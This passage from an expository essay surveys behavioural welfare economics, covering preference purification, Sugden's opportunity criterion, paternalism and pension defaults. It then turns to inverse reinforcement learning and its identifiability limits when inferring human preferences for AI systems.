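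To find out what that would be, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these advantages but is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If reasoning from these facts showed that the fruit was better, he would have the self-control to take it. But it might not show this, because there may be no correct rate for trading his health against his pleasure. He also shares Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whichever food is at the front. If he has no reason to rank one food above the other, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one he is drawn to. His choice can then depend on the display, just as Joe's does.

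A defender could answer that a truly rational person must rank all his options, so SuperReasoner would have to settle on cake or fruit arbitrarily and stick to it. But the director can't know which he would choose, and an arbitrary decision by an imaginary person is hardly a preference that Joe already has.

Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification depends on the imaginary "inner rational agent" that Sugden objected to in the case of weak will. They describe this agent as trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. Daniel Kahneman had already argued that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do, but preference purification offers one only for errors. Some psychologists distinguish slow, reflective thinking from fast, automatic thinking, but identifying the agent with the reflective kind does not help. Reflective thinking evolved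 later and may mostly assist the automatic kind, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a complete ranking by itself.

The example shows that flawless reasoning can fail to remove the effect of the display, not that it always will. If Joe takes the cake only because he thinks the fruit is plastic, SuperReasoner will know better, and SuperReasoner's choice is a good guide to what Joe wants. How far the argument undermines the case for correcting choices for error therefore depends on how often people's reasons don't settle which option to choose, and Infante and colleagues don't try to measure this.

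### Doing without true preferences

Bernheim agrees that people may have no true preferences to discover. At a given moment he might be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling about how his life is going. He thinks people combine such feelings into a single judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question, using weights that can vary with the context. A person's judgements can therefore conflict even when she understands everything.

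This view can accommodate Joe's case. If he understands what he is choosing under both displays, both choices count, and the analyst does not judge whether cake or fruit is better for him. The director can't claim that either arrangement serves Joe's preference, but she can still rule out a dish he never takes, wherever she puts it.

Infante and colleagues still see the method as similar to purification, because it also discards choices made with impaired reasoning and then relies on comparisons that don't vary with context. If nobody has context-free preferences, why should only context-free choices show what is good for them?

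Thoma (2021) tries to answer it in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, starting with a dilemma about latent preferences. If latent preferences are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is implausible for people who just like certainty in a gamble. If they are only the preferences a person would have in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. If she knew everything, she might never want to read a book again, but this doesn't show that reading is a waste of time for her today.

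Thoma's solution is to look at the desires that underlie preferences, which are about what the options are like. A customer wants her snack to be tasty, healthy and cheap, and she forms a preference between particular snacks by weighing these desires when she has to choose. She can get this wrong by her own standards. Thoma's example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie because she doesn't know that it is sweet and contains no meat. But the desires are often too vague to determine which snack she should prefer, and there are several acceptable ways to weigh a tasty, expensive snack against a cheap, bland one.

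This explains why an analyst should care whether a choice varies with the frame. If a customer never takes liquorice when chocolate is available, chocolate probably serves her desires better on any acceptable weighting. If she switches between chocolate and a banana depending on the display, the right weighting may be undetermined, and an analyst who ranked the two would be claiming more precision than her desires have. He doesn't need to suppose in either case that a rational agent inside her knows the answer.

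Thoma therefore accepts much of the critique of purification but thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives it. Sugden would stop ranking options and instead judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Thoma argues that his critique doesn't require so drastic a step. But her defence relies on the frames being varied enough. A customer who has only seen the chocolate at eye level may take it every time, even though her desires don't favour it.

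She also raises a doubt about her own position. An analyst who corrects the vegetarian's choice is still overruling her, if only about how to get what she wants. One reason for deferring to people is that they are entitled to run their own lives, even when they are wrong about what is good for them. If so, it isn't clear why they should lose that entitlement when they are wrong about how to get what they want. This is a serious objection to making the vegetarian eat the pie, but not to judging that she would have enjoyed it.

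### Rationality as coherence

Some defenders of purification deny that it needs an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2022) recounts Hausman's reply to Infante and colleagues, which concerns a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar is bad for it, but occasionally binges on it and immediately regrets it. Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. In his view, an analyst can tell this from her concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret, without a theory of how her mind produced them. Infante and colleagues answered that the example makes sense only if one assumes an inner agent.

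Beck thinks the two sides are stuck because they have different ideas of rationality. On a procedural view, a preference is rational if the person arrived at it by reasoning correctly, so anyone looking for rational preferences has to suppose that some process in the person's mind could produce them. On a structural view, rationality depends on how a person's attitudes fit together. Someone is irrational if she believes that it is raining, that the match is off if it is raining, and that the match is on. She is irrational however she came by these beliefs, even if a billionaire paid her a fortune to hold them.

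Beck proposes to define purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes met certain requirements of coherence. Because this definition relies on a standard for judging her attitudes, not on an account of how her mind works, it answers the charge that purification depends on bad psychology.

It gives the analyst less help in finding the purified preference. The woman would be coherent if she preferred fruit, but she might also be coherent if she cared less about her health and no longer regretted the cake. Hausman's verdict is convincing because so much else about her points towards fruit. Joe has no such regrets, and he would be coherent with either ranking. Beck accepts that his account faces its own challenges, and suggests meeting them by treating purified preferences as evidence of welfare, as Hausman and McPherson do with preferences generally. The analyst then doesn't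 have to claim that he has found what Joe really wants, but he still has to give some reason to think that the purified ranking is better evidence than Joe's inconsistent choices.

### Where correction works and where it fails

Correction works best when the mistake is about a fact and the analyst can check it without knowing the person's tastes. Infante and colleagues accept one such case themselves. Energy companies sometimes sell the same gas or electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest for the amount they use. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so an analyst can find the mistake by calculating what each tariff would cost. Sam's mistake with the spoonful of wasabi is nearly as easy to identify, provided somebody asks him what he thought it was.

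Wrong forecasts are harder to correct. Bernheim and Rangel count them as misunderstandings, so an analyst may discount Maria's choice if she orders curry while hungry and will eat it when full. But he needs evidence of how much she enjoys curry when full. For a choice she makes only once, such as having a child, he can't get that kind of evidence from her own experience in time.

Neither method helps much when a person has adapted to deprivation, because her choices may be the same in every frame and contain no error to correct.

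Correction works worst when there is no preference to recover. The city's form offers Priya a bus pass or £40, and she ticks whichever box comes first. An economist who assumes that she has a latent preference can treat the order of the boxes as a bias, see that she takes each option half the time, and conclude that the pass is worth exactly £40 to her. If he then raises the cash to £42 and she still ticks the first box, he will have to conclude that the pass is worth £42 as well. Bernheim and Rangel's method at least leaves the two options unranked. If she would take the pass over £10 and £400 over the pass, whatever the order, the analyst can rely on those two comparisons, but he can't say whether the pass or the £40 that the city is offering would be better for her.

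## Judging welfare when no single preference can be recovered

Even if Priya has no preference between the pass and £40, the city may have to give everyone one or the other. An official cannot infer from her choices which is better for her, so he needs other evidence or another standard. Hausman (2022) observes in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* that economists who equated welfare with preference satisfaction could let individuals settle what made them better off. He thinks the findings of behavioural economics undermine that deference.

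### Preferences as evidence

The smallest change is to keep using preferences but trust them only in some circumstances. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that economists can do this without any theory of what welfare is. If people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. The argument is a partial defence of cost-benefit analysis, which measures a policy's benefits by what people would pay for them.

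Suppose residents would each pay £30 a year for a barrier against motorway noise, mainly to protect the owls in a nearby wood. An analyst should hesitate to count this as a benefit of £30 a year to each resident.

An analyst can use these conditions to decide when to stop relying on preferences, but not what to use instead. Priya is informed, competent and thinking of herself, yet she has no preference that could serve as evidence of her welfare. A woman who has stopped wanting what she cannot have may also seem to meet every condition.

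Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that Hausman and McPherson have not yet shown preferences to be reliable enough. Checking their reliability requires another measure of welfare, just as checking a thermometer requires another way of measuring temperature, and choosing that measure seems to require the theory of welfare that Hausman and McPherson hoped to do without. Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, makes the related point that policy-makers still need some way to link preferences to well-being, even if they take no side on what well-being is.

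An analyst can still judge some choices by testing those where all plausible theories of welfare agree. Hardly anyone thinks people are better off paying more for the same electricity, so the analyst can learn how well customers choose tariffs by counting how many find the cheapest. But this is little evidence of how well they choose careers. Theories of welfare differ much more about what makes a career good for someone, so there is no agreed standard for checking those choices.

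### Opportunities instead of preferences

Sugden proposes judging arrangements by what they allow people to choose. In an example from his *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), he goes into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passes a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He wants something cold but dislikes sweetness, and isn't sure which matters more to him. He buys a drink, but would not have if the shop had put them on a lower shelf.

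An analyst can't infer from this that the drink made him better off. Sugden thinks being able to buy it was still valuable to him, because he values being able to satisfy his desires as he experiences them, however unstable they are. He finds that he endorses this value judgement on reflection, even if he doesn't endorse his preference for the drink.

To show that the idea is coherent, he imagines another man called Joe, whose attitude to risk depends on his mood. Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. He prefers the ticket to £11 when he is unhappy, but prefers £9 to the ticket when he is happy. If he is unhappy first and happy later, he buys the ticket, sells it and loses £2.

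An official who wanted to satisfy Joe's preferences would restrict him. If she sided with the unhappy Joe, she would let him buy the ticket but not sell it, and if she sided with the happy Joe, she would stop him from buying it. She would not allow both however she weighted the two moods, because in either mood Joe thinks that buying and then selling is worse than doing nothing. Sugden replies that Joe can value being free to do both. He wanted the ticket when he bought it and wanted to sell it when he sold it, and he need not disown either action.

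Sugden turns this into a rule for comparing sets of options. One option weakly dominates another if every preference ranking the person might have places it at least as high. A set R then offers at least as much opportunity as a set S if:

for every option v in S, some option w in R weakly dominates v

If Joe's only option is to keep his money, also letting him choose to lose £2 adds nothing, because he would never want to. But if his only option is to hold the ticket he bought for £11, letting him sell it at a total loss of £2 does add something, because he would want to sell when happy. The rule therefore favours letting Joe sell.

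Bernheim and Rangel also look for agreement, but they look for it among a person's trustworthy choices and use it to rank her outcomes. Sugden ranks her opportunities instead, using agreement among the preferences she might have. His rule works when preferences are absent, incoherent or dependent on framing, but an analyst can't use it to tell whether Joe is better off after losing £2.

### Opportunity and self-control

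The rule has an awkward result for people who want to restrain themselves. Suppose Maria can set a limit on her phone that blocks videos at midnight, so that all she can do then is sleep. She can already choose to sleep without the limit, so by Sugden's rule, being able to set it adds nothing to her opportunities.

Sugden accepts that people may have good reason to restrict themselves. For example, someone who enjoys a drink might support laws that limit people's ability to make serious long-term decisions while drunk. Sugden considers such cases exceptional, at least for people who value consumer choice, and leaves them out of his analysis.

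Fumagalli (2022) replies in *Preferences versus opportunities* that they are common. The phone experiment supports him in one area of life, since most participants who could limit their own use did so. The gym contracts are weaker support, because many people who took them had probably misjudged the contracts' value.

Fumagalli also questions Sugden's assumption that a responsible person identifies with all her actions, past, present and future. He sees no reason for an official to favour the preferences Maria has when she acts over those she has when she plans or reflects. Sugden's view is plausible for someone buying a cold drink, a choice few people would later disown, but much less plausible for a smoker who has tried four times to quit.

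### Measuring opportunity

An official can't always rank options by Sugden's criterion alone. If one café sells tea and coffee and another sells only tea, the first offers more opportunity. But if the second sells tea and cocoa, the official needs a further standard to rank them, because each offers something the other doesn't. Fumagalli points out that many real comparisons are like this. A new road may give drivers a faster route but deprive residents of a quiet street.

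Counting the options would not help much, since ten almost identical teas may add less opportunity than one coffee. An analyst would normally use people's preferences to decide how much a difference between options matters, but Sugden wants to define opportunity independently of preferences. He has suggested that real income, meaning what people's money can buy, is a reasonable measure of opportunity in competitive markets. Fumagalli replies that many markets are not competitive.

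Extra options can also do harm. Fumagalli mentions the strain of making decisions, the risk of addiction, and situations in which everyone ends up worse off because everyone can cheat. He adds that Sugden judges policies against the existing distribution of resources. If some people are poor because of past injustice, this starting point may help perpetuate that injustice.

Fumagalli concludes that opportunities are no more reliable or informative than informed preferences as a basis for welfare economics. He also argues that economists can usually reconstruct informed preferences from people's choices, despite inconsistencies. Even if he is right, this doesn't help when they can't, as in Priya's case. His criticisms do show that Sugden's criterion is a poor measure of welfare, but an official can still use it to check whether a policy removes something people might want.

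### Asking people how their lives are going

A more direct approach is to ask people how they feel during the day, or how satisfied they are with their lives overall. These surveys don't rely on choices, so an analyst can use them when people have no preference, contradict themselves or act against their own judgement.

Surveys can also reveal mistakes that are not apparent from people's choices. Sunstein (2020), in an article also called *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, cites Steven Levitt's study of people who tossed a coin to help them make major decisions, such as whether to leave a job. People whose toss favoured a change were more likely to make one, and reported being happier six months later. Since the toss was random, the difference is unlikely to be due to how happy they were beforehand. But the participants had volunteered because they were undecided, so the result may not apply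 to people who are sure they want to stay.

Framing affects survey answers too. If a questionnaire asks Maria about her debts just before it asks how satisfied she is with her life, she may give her debts more weight than she otherwise would. An analyst can reduce this problem by randomising the order of the questions, but this won't remove the effect of low expectations.

Sunstein adds that people reasonably care about more than how they feel. One of his examples is Mary, a professional tennis player who doesn't find tennis much fun but wants to see how good she can get. An analyst who looked only at her mood might conclude that she should retire. Asking her how satisfied she is with her life could be a better guide to her welfare, because she can take her ambition into account when she answers. But two people with equally good lives may give different answers because they judge their lives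 by different standards.

### Lists of goods and capabilities

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach focuses on what people are able to do and be. Sen contrasts someone fasting with someone starving. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat.

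Nussbaum's approach resembles Sugden's concern with opportunity, but she lists particular capabilities that she thinks a decent life requires, whereas Sugden counts any option a person might want. An official with such a list can recognise that a village without clean water is badly off even if nobody there complains, and that a mother who accepts harm to protect her child has lost something even though she preferred to do it.

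It is hard to decide how much each item on the list matters to a particular person. Suppose a nurse could earn more abroad but would rarely see her family. An official may be certain that income and family life are both good for her and still not know whether she should go. Sunstein thinks such differences between people are a problem for objective theories, because there are many kinds of good life. He accepts that some lives are bad on any reasonable view, such as those that are painful, brutal or short. The lists are therefore more useful for identifying serious deprivation than for choosing between a bus pass and £40.

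### Using people's values

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose that policy-makers rely on people's values instead of their preferences. A preference is a ranking of particular options, whereas a value is something a person cares about more lastingly and can use to judge how her life is going. For example, Mary still values excellence at tennis, even though she may prefer staying in bed to practising on a wet morning.

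People's values differ, and this approach allows for these differences better than a single list does. It also handles many failures of will and framing effects well. Maria may value her health as much at midnight as when she planned to go to bed at eleven, and shoppers don't usually change what they care about when a shop rearranges its shelves.

But knowing someone's values may not be enough to rank her options. Priya values both seeing her sister and being free of debt, which is why she can't decide. People may also give respectable answers when an official asks what they value. Or their values may make their lives worse, like those of the man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful.

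### Who may overrule a choice

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Sunstein defends a presumption against it that officials can sometimes set aside. They should treat each person as the best judge of what will promote her own well-being, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Even then, they may overrule her if her choice would make her life go badly on any reasonable view, though he thinks they should be very cautious about doing so. To apply the presumption, he suggests asking:

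- What do people choose when they are informed?
- What do they choose when they have to make an active choice?
- What do they choose when they are free of biases such as present bias or unrealistic optimism?
- What do they choose when they consider all the relevant features of each option?

In one of his cases, Sarah is buying a new car and turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. If most buyers want the package once they know how much it reduces the risk of an accident, an official has some reason to doubt that her refusal was good for her. But she may be an unusually careful driver or have a better use for the money.

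Bernheim offers a firmer limit on paternalism. He would correct people's mistakes about how to achieve an aim but defer to their judgements about what they want for its own sake. Sunstein replies that the limit depends on how one describes the aim. Norma wants an apple, perhaps only because she expects it to be tasty or healthy, and she may want a good snack only because it will improve her afternoon. If her real aim is to have a good life, an official could treat almost any of her choices as a mistaken means to it.

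Critics of paternalism doubt that officials know enough to overrule people. John Stuart Mill argued that ordinary people know far more about their own interests than anyone else can, while society has to rely on general assumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the individual. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about how little planners know. Officials are also prone to error. They may exaggerate a risk that has been in the news, or favour a policy because its benefits will appear before the next election. Goodin's official also needs to save face when his own policy fails, though not when a smoker's resolve does.

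Officials who make such errors may still judge some things better than the people they overrule. An official with accident records may estimate the benefit of a camera better than a driver can, but he is unlikely to know better than she does how much she enjoys a cigarette. Sunstein's questions help because the official answers them by looking at other people's choices rather than his own tastes. But the answers may conflict. If Infante and colleagues are right that people have no inner rational agent, even informed and attentive people may keep choosing differently when the display changes.

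The cafeteria display that Sunstein and Thaler discuss is a nudge, meaning it influences people's choices without limiting their freedom. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives the example of a car park whose exit gate opens only after drivers take back their credit cards. This nudge is easy to defend because hardly anyone wants to leave a card behind. A nudge is harder to defend when people want different things, or when nobody can tell what they want.

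### Choosing a default pension contribution

Suppose an employer must choose a default pension contribution of either 3 or 8 per cent of pay. Maria earns £2,000 a month, so the higher rate would take an extra £100 a month from her pay. Like many employees in studies of pension defaults, she would keep whichever rate her employer chose. Bernheim and Rangel's method therefore can't rank the two rates. The table shows what the employer might conclude by other methods.

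| Approach | What the employer considers | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences as evidence, or Sunstein's presumption | What informed staff pick when they have to choose | 8 per cent, if most of them pick it |
| Opportunity | Which rates staff can choose | No verdict, if changing the rate is easy |
| Life satisfaction | How staff rate their lives a year later | Perhaps 3 per cent |
| Objective goods | Whether staff can meet their needs now and in retirement | 8 per cent, unless they need the money now |
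| Values | What each employee cares about | Varies between employees |

The first verdict depends on how much each employee stands to lose, as well as on how many choose each rate. Suppose 70 out of 100 informed employees pick 8 per cent, and each would lose £1,000 over her lifetime if she were stuck at 3 per cent. The other 30 have expensive debts, and each would lose £3,000 if she were stuck at 8 per cent. If nobody changed the default, a default of 8 per cent would cost the staff £90,000 in total and a default of 3 per cent would cost them £70,000. The lower default would do less harm, even though most employees would choose the higher rate.

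By Sugden's criterion, the two defaults are equally good if employees can switch without effort. If switching takes two hours of paperwork, employees can get 3 per cent without the paperwork only under one default and 8 per cent only under the other, so neither default offers everything the other does. The employer could improve either by shortening the form. The criterion also favours letting Maria withdraw her savings early, whereas an official worried about her self-control might want to prevent it.

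The survey might favour 3 per cent only because the employer conducted it too soon. After a year, Maria has given up £1,200 in pay and received no pension. The employer could survey her again in retirement, but by then she may have got used to living on less. Someone who judges welfare by objective goods can compare her likely retirement income with the cost of food, heating and housing. They might even favour making 8 per cent compulsory, which is worse by Sugden's criterion because it removes an option that some employees may want.

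Maria's values would help the employer if she cared most about not depending on her family in old age. But if she also wants to help her brother through college now, the employer faces much the same conflict that kept Priya from deciding.

A critic of paternalism would also ask what the employer stands to gain. If the employer matches employees' contributions, a 3 per cent default saves it money, which gives it a reason to find the case for 3 per cent convincing. The employer could avoid recommending either rate by requiring everyone to choose, but it would still have to decide what to deduct from the pay of employees who never return the form.

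## Inferring goals from behaviour in machine learning

A computer system may have to choose on people's behalf thousands of times a day. Engineers train many such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This requires a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. For chess the rule is easy to write: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that it is often unclear what rule would teach a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

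In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked backwards from a person's observed behaviour to a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Engineers can then train a system on that function, including for situations the person never faced. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

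The method extends revealed preference from single choices to sequences of choices. Economists independently developed almost the same mathematics and use it to estimate, for example, how a lower tax on new cars would affect people's welfare in Denmark.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. Maria's taking the bus to work is consistent with her caring about nothing, because all her options would then be equally good. Early methods avoided this answer by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But people don't always feel strongly about what they do, so that reward function may not be theirs.

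Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes nothing about which option is best. Other differences matter a great deal. Suppose Maria could cycle to work, which is worth −6 to her, but always walks to the bus stop and takes the bus. Two possible explanations are:

| | Walk to the stop | Bus ride | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She mildly dislikes both | −1 | −3 | −4 |
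| She loves the walk and hates the bus | 4 | −8 | −4 |

Under both explanations, the bus is better than cycling, so her commute can't show which is right. Suppose the city moves the stop to her front door. If the first explanation is right, she keeps taking the bus and is better off by 1. If the second is right, she loses the walk, switches to cycling and is worse off by 2.

An observer can construct such alternatives by giving each situation an arbitrary number h and changing the reward for each step:

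new reward = old reward + h(next situation) − h(current situation)

Here h is 5 at the bus stop and 0 at home and at work, so the formula adds 5 on the way to the stop and subtracts it again on the ride. If she discounts the future, the observer must also discount h for the next situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can never determine rewards more precisely than this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for more general environments, where behaviour also leaves open the rewards for things the person never does.

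### Allowing for noise

Real people are less regular than this. If Maria takes the bus on most days but sometimes cycles, no model in which she always picks the option with the highest observed reward will fit, unless she is indifferent. The usual repair is to assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(λV(a)) / Σ exp(λV(b))

V(a) is the total reward she can expect if she chooses a, and the sum runs over all her options b. The parameter λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. When λ is 0 she chooses at random, and as it grows she approaches perfect consistency. If λ is 1 and the expected total reward from taking the bus is 1 higher than from cycling, she takes the bus 73 per cent of the time.

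An engineer works backwards from how often she takes each option:

V(bus) − V(cycling) = ln(P(bus) / P(cycling)) / λ

This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would have her cycling half the time. But it gives only the difference between the options' total rewards, so it doesn't show whether she enjoys the walk to the stop. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a method based on this kind of noise as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

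How we interpret the noise affects what we conclude about welfare. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but for reasons the observer can't entirely see. On that reading, Maria cycles on days when cycling suits her better, perhaps because the weather is good. If the noise is error instead, she would have been better off taking the bus on those days, though the formula fits her choices equally well under either interpretation.

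### What noise does to a lapse

The model goes wrong when people's errors follow a pattern. Suppose watching videos gives Maria 4 units of benefit tonight, while going to bed on time gives her 10 tomorrow. Because of her present bias, she gives tomorrow's benefit half weight at midnight, so she compares 4 with 5. With a λ of 1, she goes to bed on time on 73 nights out of 100.

An engineer who doesn't know about the bias and takes λ to be 1 will infer that sleep is better for her by only 1 unit, when by her own long-term standards it is better by 6. If he takes λ to be one-sixth, he will infer the right difference but attribute her late nights to carelessness. More nights of data won't correct either mistake. If sleep were worth 6 to her rather than 10, at midnight she would value the videos at 4 and sleep at 3, and would usually stay up. He would then conclude that the videos were better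 for her and that the nights when she went to bed were her mistakes.

He could discover the bias by looking at her plans. In the original example, both of his explanations imply that she would choose sleep 73 per cent of the time if she chose on Sunday for Monday night. But on Sunday she gives both benefits half weight and compares 2 with 5, so she chooses sleep about 95 per cent of the time.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to build such biases into the inference. The paper's program estimated a person's preferences, false beliefs and present bias together. In one example, a simulated diner sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another doughnut shop was nearer to where he started. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he should have gone to the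 nearer shop. Giving in to temptation explains his route better, but he may also have thought the nearer shop was closed.

In another example, the diner went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by a longer route that avoided temptation. A model without present bias inferred that he preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a 59 per cent probability that he preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought he preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The example usefully shows that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but it is weak evidence that the program was right, because the human judges were almost evenly divided and the diner was simulated. The researchers wanted a better standard than people's guesses.

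### The opposite preference fits too

Evans and colleagues knew which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could discover a person's preferences and biases together without such knowledge. They proved that behaviour alone is not enough, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The argument for the most striking part of their result goes as follows:

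1. Write π for everything the person would do. The observer tries to explain π by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases.
2. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.
3. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative: (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p picks the best option, −p picks the worst.
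4. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two reversals cancel out.
5. So whenever a pair fits, the opposite preferences pursued by the opposite planner fit equally well.

If Maria always takes the bus instead of cycling, for example, at least four explanations are consistent with her behaviour:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The bus more than cycling | Picks what she wants most |
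| Cycling more than the bus | Picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the bus regardless |
| To do whatever she in fact does | Picks what she wants most |

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce each explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the first two explanations are about equally simple. The last two are among the simplest of all, because a program that reproduces Maria's behaviour needs only a small addition to produce either one. The last is close to the received view in welfare economics.

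A realistic explanation is probably much longer. It has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a realistic explanation. They also assume a reasonable programming language, because any explanation could be the shortest in a sufficiently strange one. But even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not distinguish Maria's preferences from their opposites.

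Watching her in more situations would help with the bus stop but not with this problem, because π already specifies what she does in every situation. Economists who try to purify preferences face a smaller version of the problem when they must decide whether owners overvalue their mugs or choosers undervalue them.

Almost everyone would reject the explanation that Maria wants to cycle but is hopeless at getting what she wants, because of what they already assume about human beings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem therefore shows that an engineer can't avoid making assumptions about rationality by collecting more data on behaviour, not that inferring preferences from behaviour is impossible.

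### Assumptions that restore the inference

An engineer can make the problem solvable by making assumptions about some of the unknowns. Rawat and Rust describe several ways economists do this. They may assume that people's beliefs about what will happen are accurate, that they discount the future at a known rate, and that one option in every situation has a known reward. If the engineer assumes that the walk to the stop is worth −1 to Maria, he can work out that the bus ride is worth −3. But if she enjoys the walk, his model can fit her commute perfectly and still make wrong predictions about what she will do when the stop moves.

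The reward someone is pursuing is sometimes easy to identify. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, and Rawat and Rust cite research that used this assumption to infer what players believed about their own serves. Few people have such clear aims when they choose a flat or a job.

Comparing a person's behaviour across environments can replace some of the assumptions needed to infer her goals. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that a noisily rational person's rewards can be recovered by observing her pursue them in two sufficiently different environments. If the bus stopped at Maria's door for a month, her choices that month would show how she values the ride itself compared with cycling. This works only if her rewards stay the same when the stop moves, and if noisy rationality is the right model of her errors.

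According to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), an observer can more easily learn how someone trades off two kinds of mistake when the decisions are more uncertain. A cautious doctor and a bold one will treat a clear case the same way, so only doubtful cases reveal how much each minds missing an illness compared with treating a healthy patient. The result covers some people who decide suboptimally, but it applies only to single yes-or-no decisions.

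*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes learning how people behave from cases in which their rewards are already known. An engineer might pay people for points in a game, observe how they fall short of the best score, and use the results to infer the aims of other people. This replaces a guess about human error with evidence. But someone still has to know the true rewards in the training cases, and the mistakes people make in a game may be quite different from those they make when deciding whether to go to bed.

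### When the bias is known

Even knowing a person's bias exactly may not be enough to infer her goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who discount the future hyperbolically, for instance by giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In their example, the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefits one step after that. Before she joins, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

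Her behaviour then depends on whether she foresees this. A naive person joins and never exercises, a sophisticated one doesn't join, and a "resolute" one joins and sticks to the plan. Skalse and Abate model a noisy version of each type. They prove that, in almost any environment where every episode must end, at least two reward functions fit the person's behaviour, even with unlimited data, but imply different best actions for someone who discounts at a steady rate.

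Maria's late nights help show why. Suppose an engineer knows that she gives tomorrow half weight, and infers from her choices at midnight that sleep counts for 3 in her decision and videos for 4. Sleep may be worth 6 to her tomorrow, in which case she would be better off sleeping. Or it may be worth 3 to her tonight, because she likes lying down, and nothing tomorrow, in which case she would be better off watching videos. Her choices on Sunday would distinguish between these two explanations, but the theorem implies that others would remain.

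The proof doesn't show how often an engineer would choose the wrong reward or how much harm that would do. It also uses steady discounting as the standard for a good decision, which Sugden would reject. But it undermines the hope that engineers could recover people's real preferences just by adding the right bias to the model.

How much this matters depends on what the reward is used for. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses to other players, instead of trying to recover a player's exact reward. That is a sensible aim for predicting or imitating behaviour. Rawat and Rust likewise note that some predictions about new policies hold whichever of the possible rewards is correct. But predictive success is not enough for judging welfare, because two rewards that predict the same behaviour can imply different conclusions about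 whether Maria is better off.

### Preferences a system should not simply serve

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asks what an AI system should be designed to act on. One candidate is the preferences a person reveals through behaviour. This is practical because the data are available and the system can respond without waiting for instructions. But he notes that behaviour reveals little about what people prefer in rare situations such as emergencies, where a wrong guess could matter most.

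His main objections would apply even if engineers inferred preferences perfectly:

- People prefer some things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or extreme impatience, or because they want to hurt themselves.
- People have preferences about how others behave, including in private, and some people want others to suffer.
- People who have had few opportunities may want less because they have adapted to having little.

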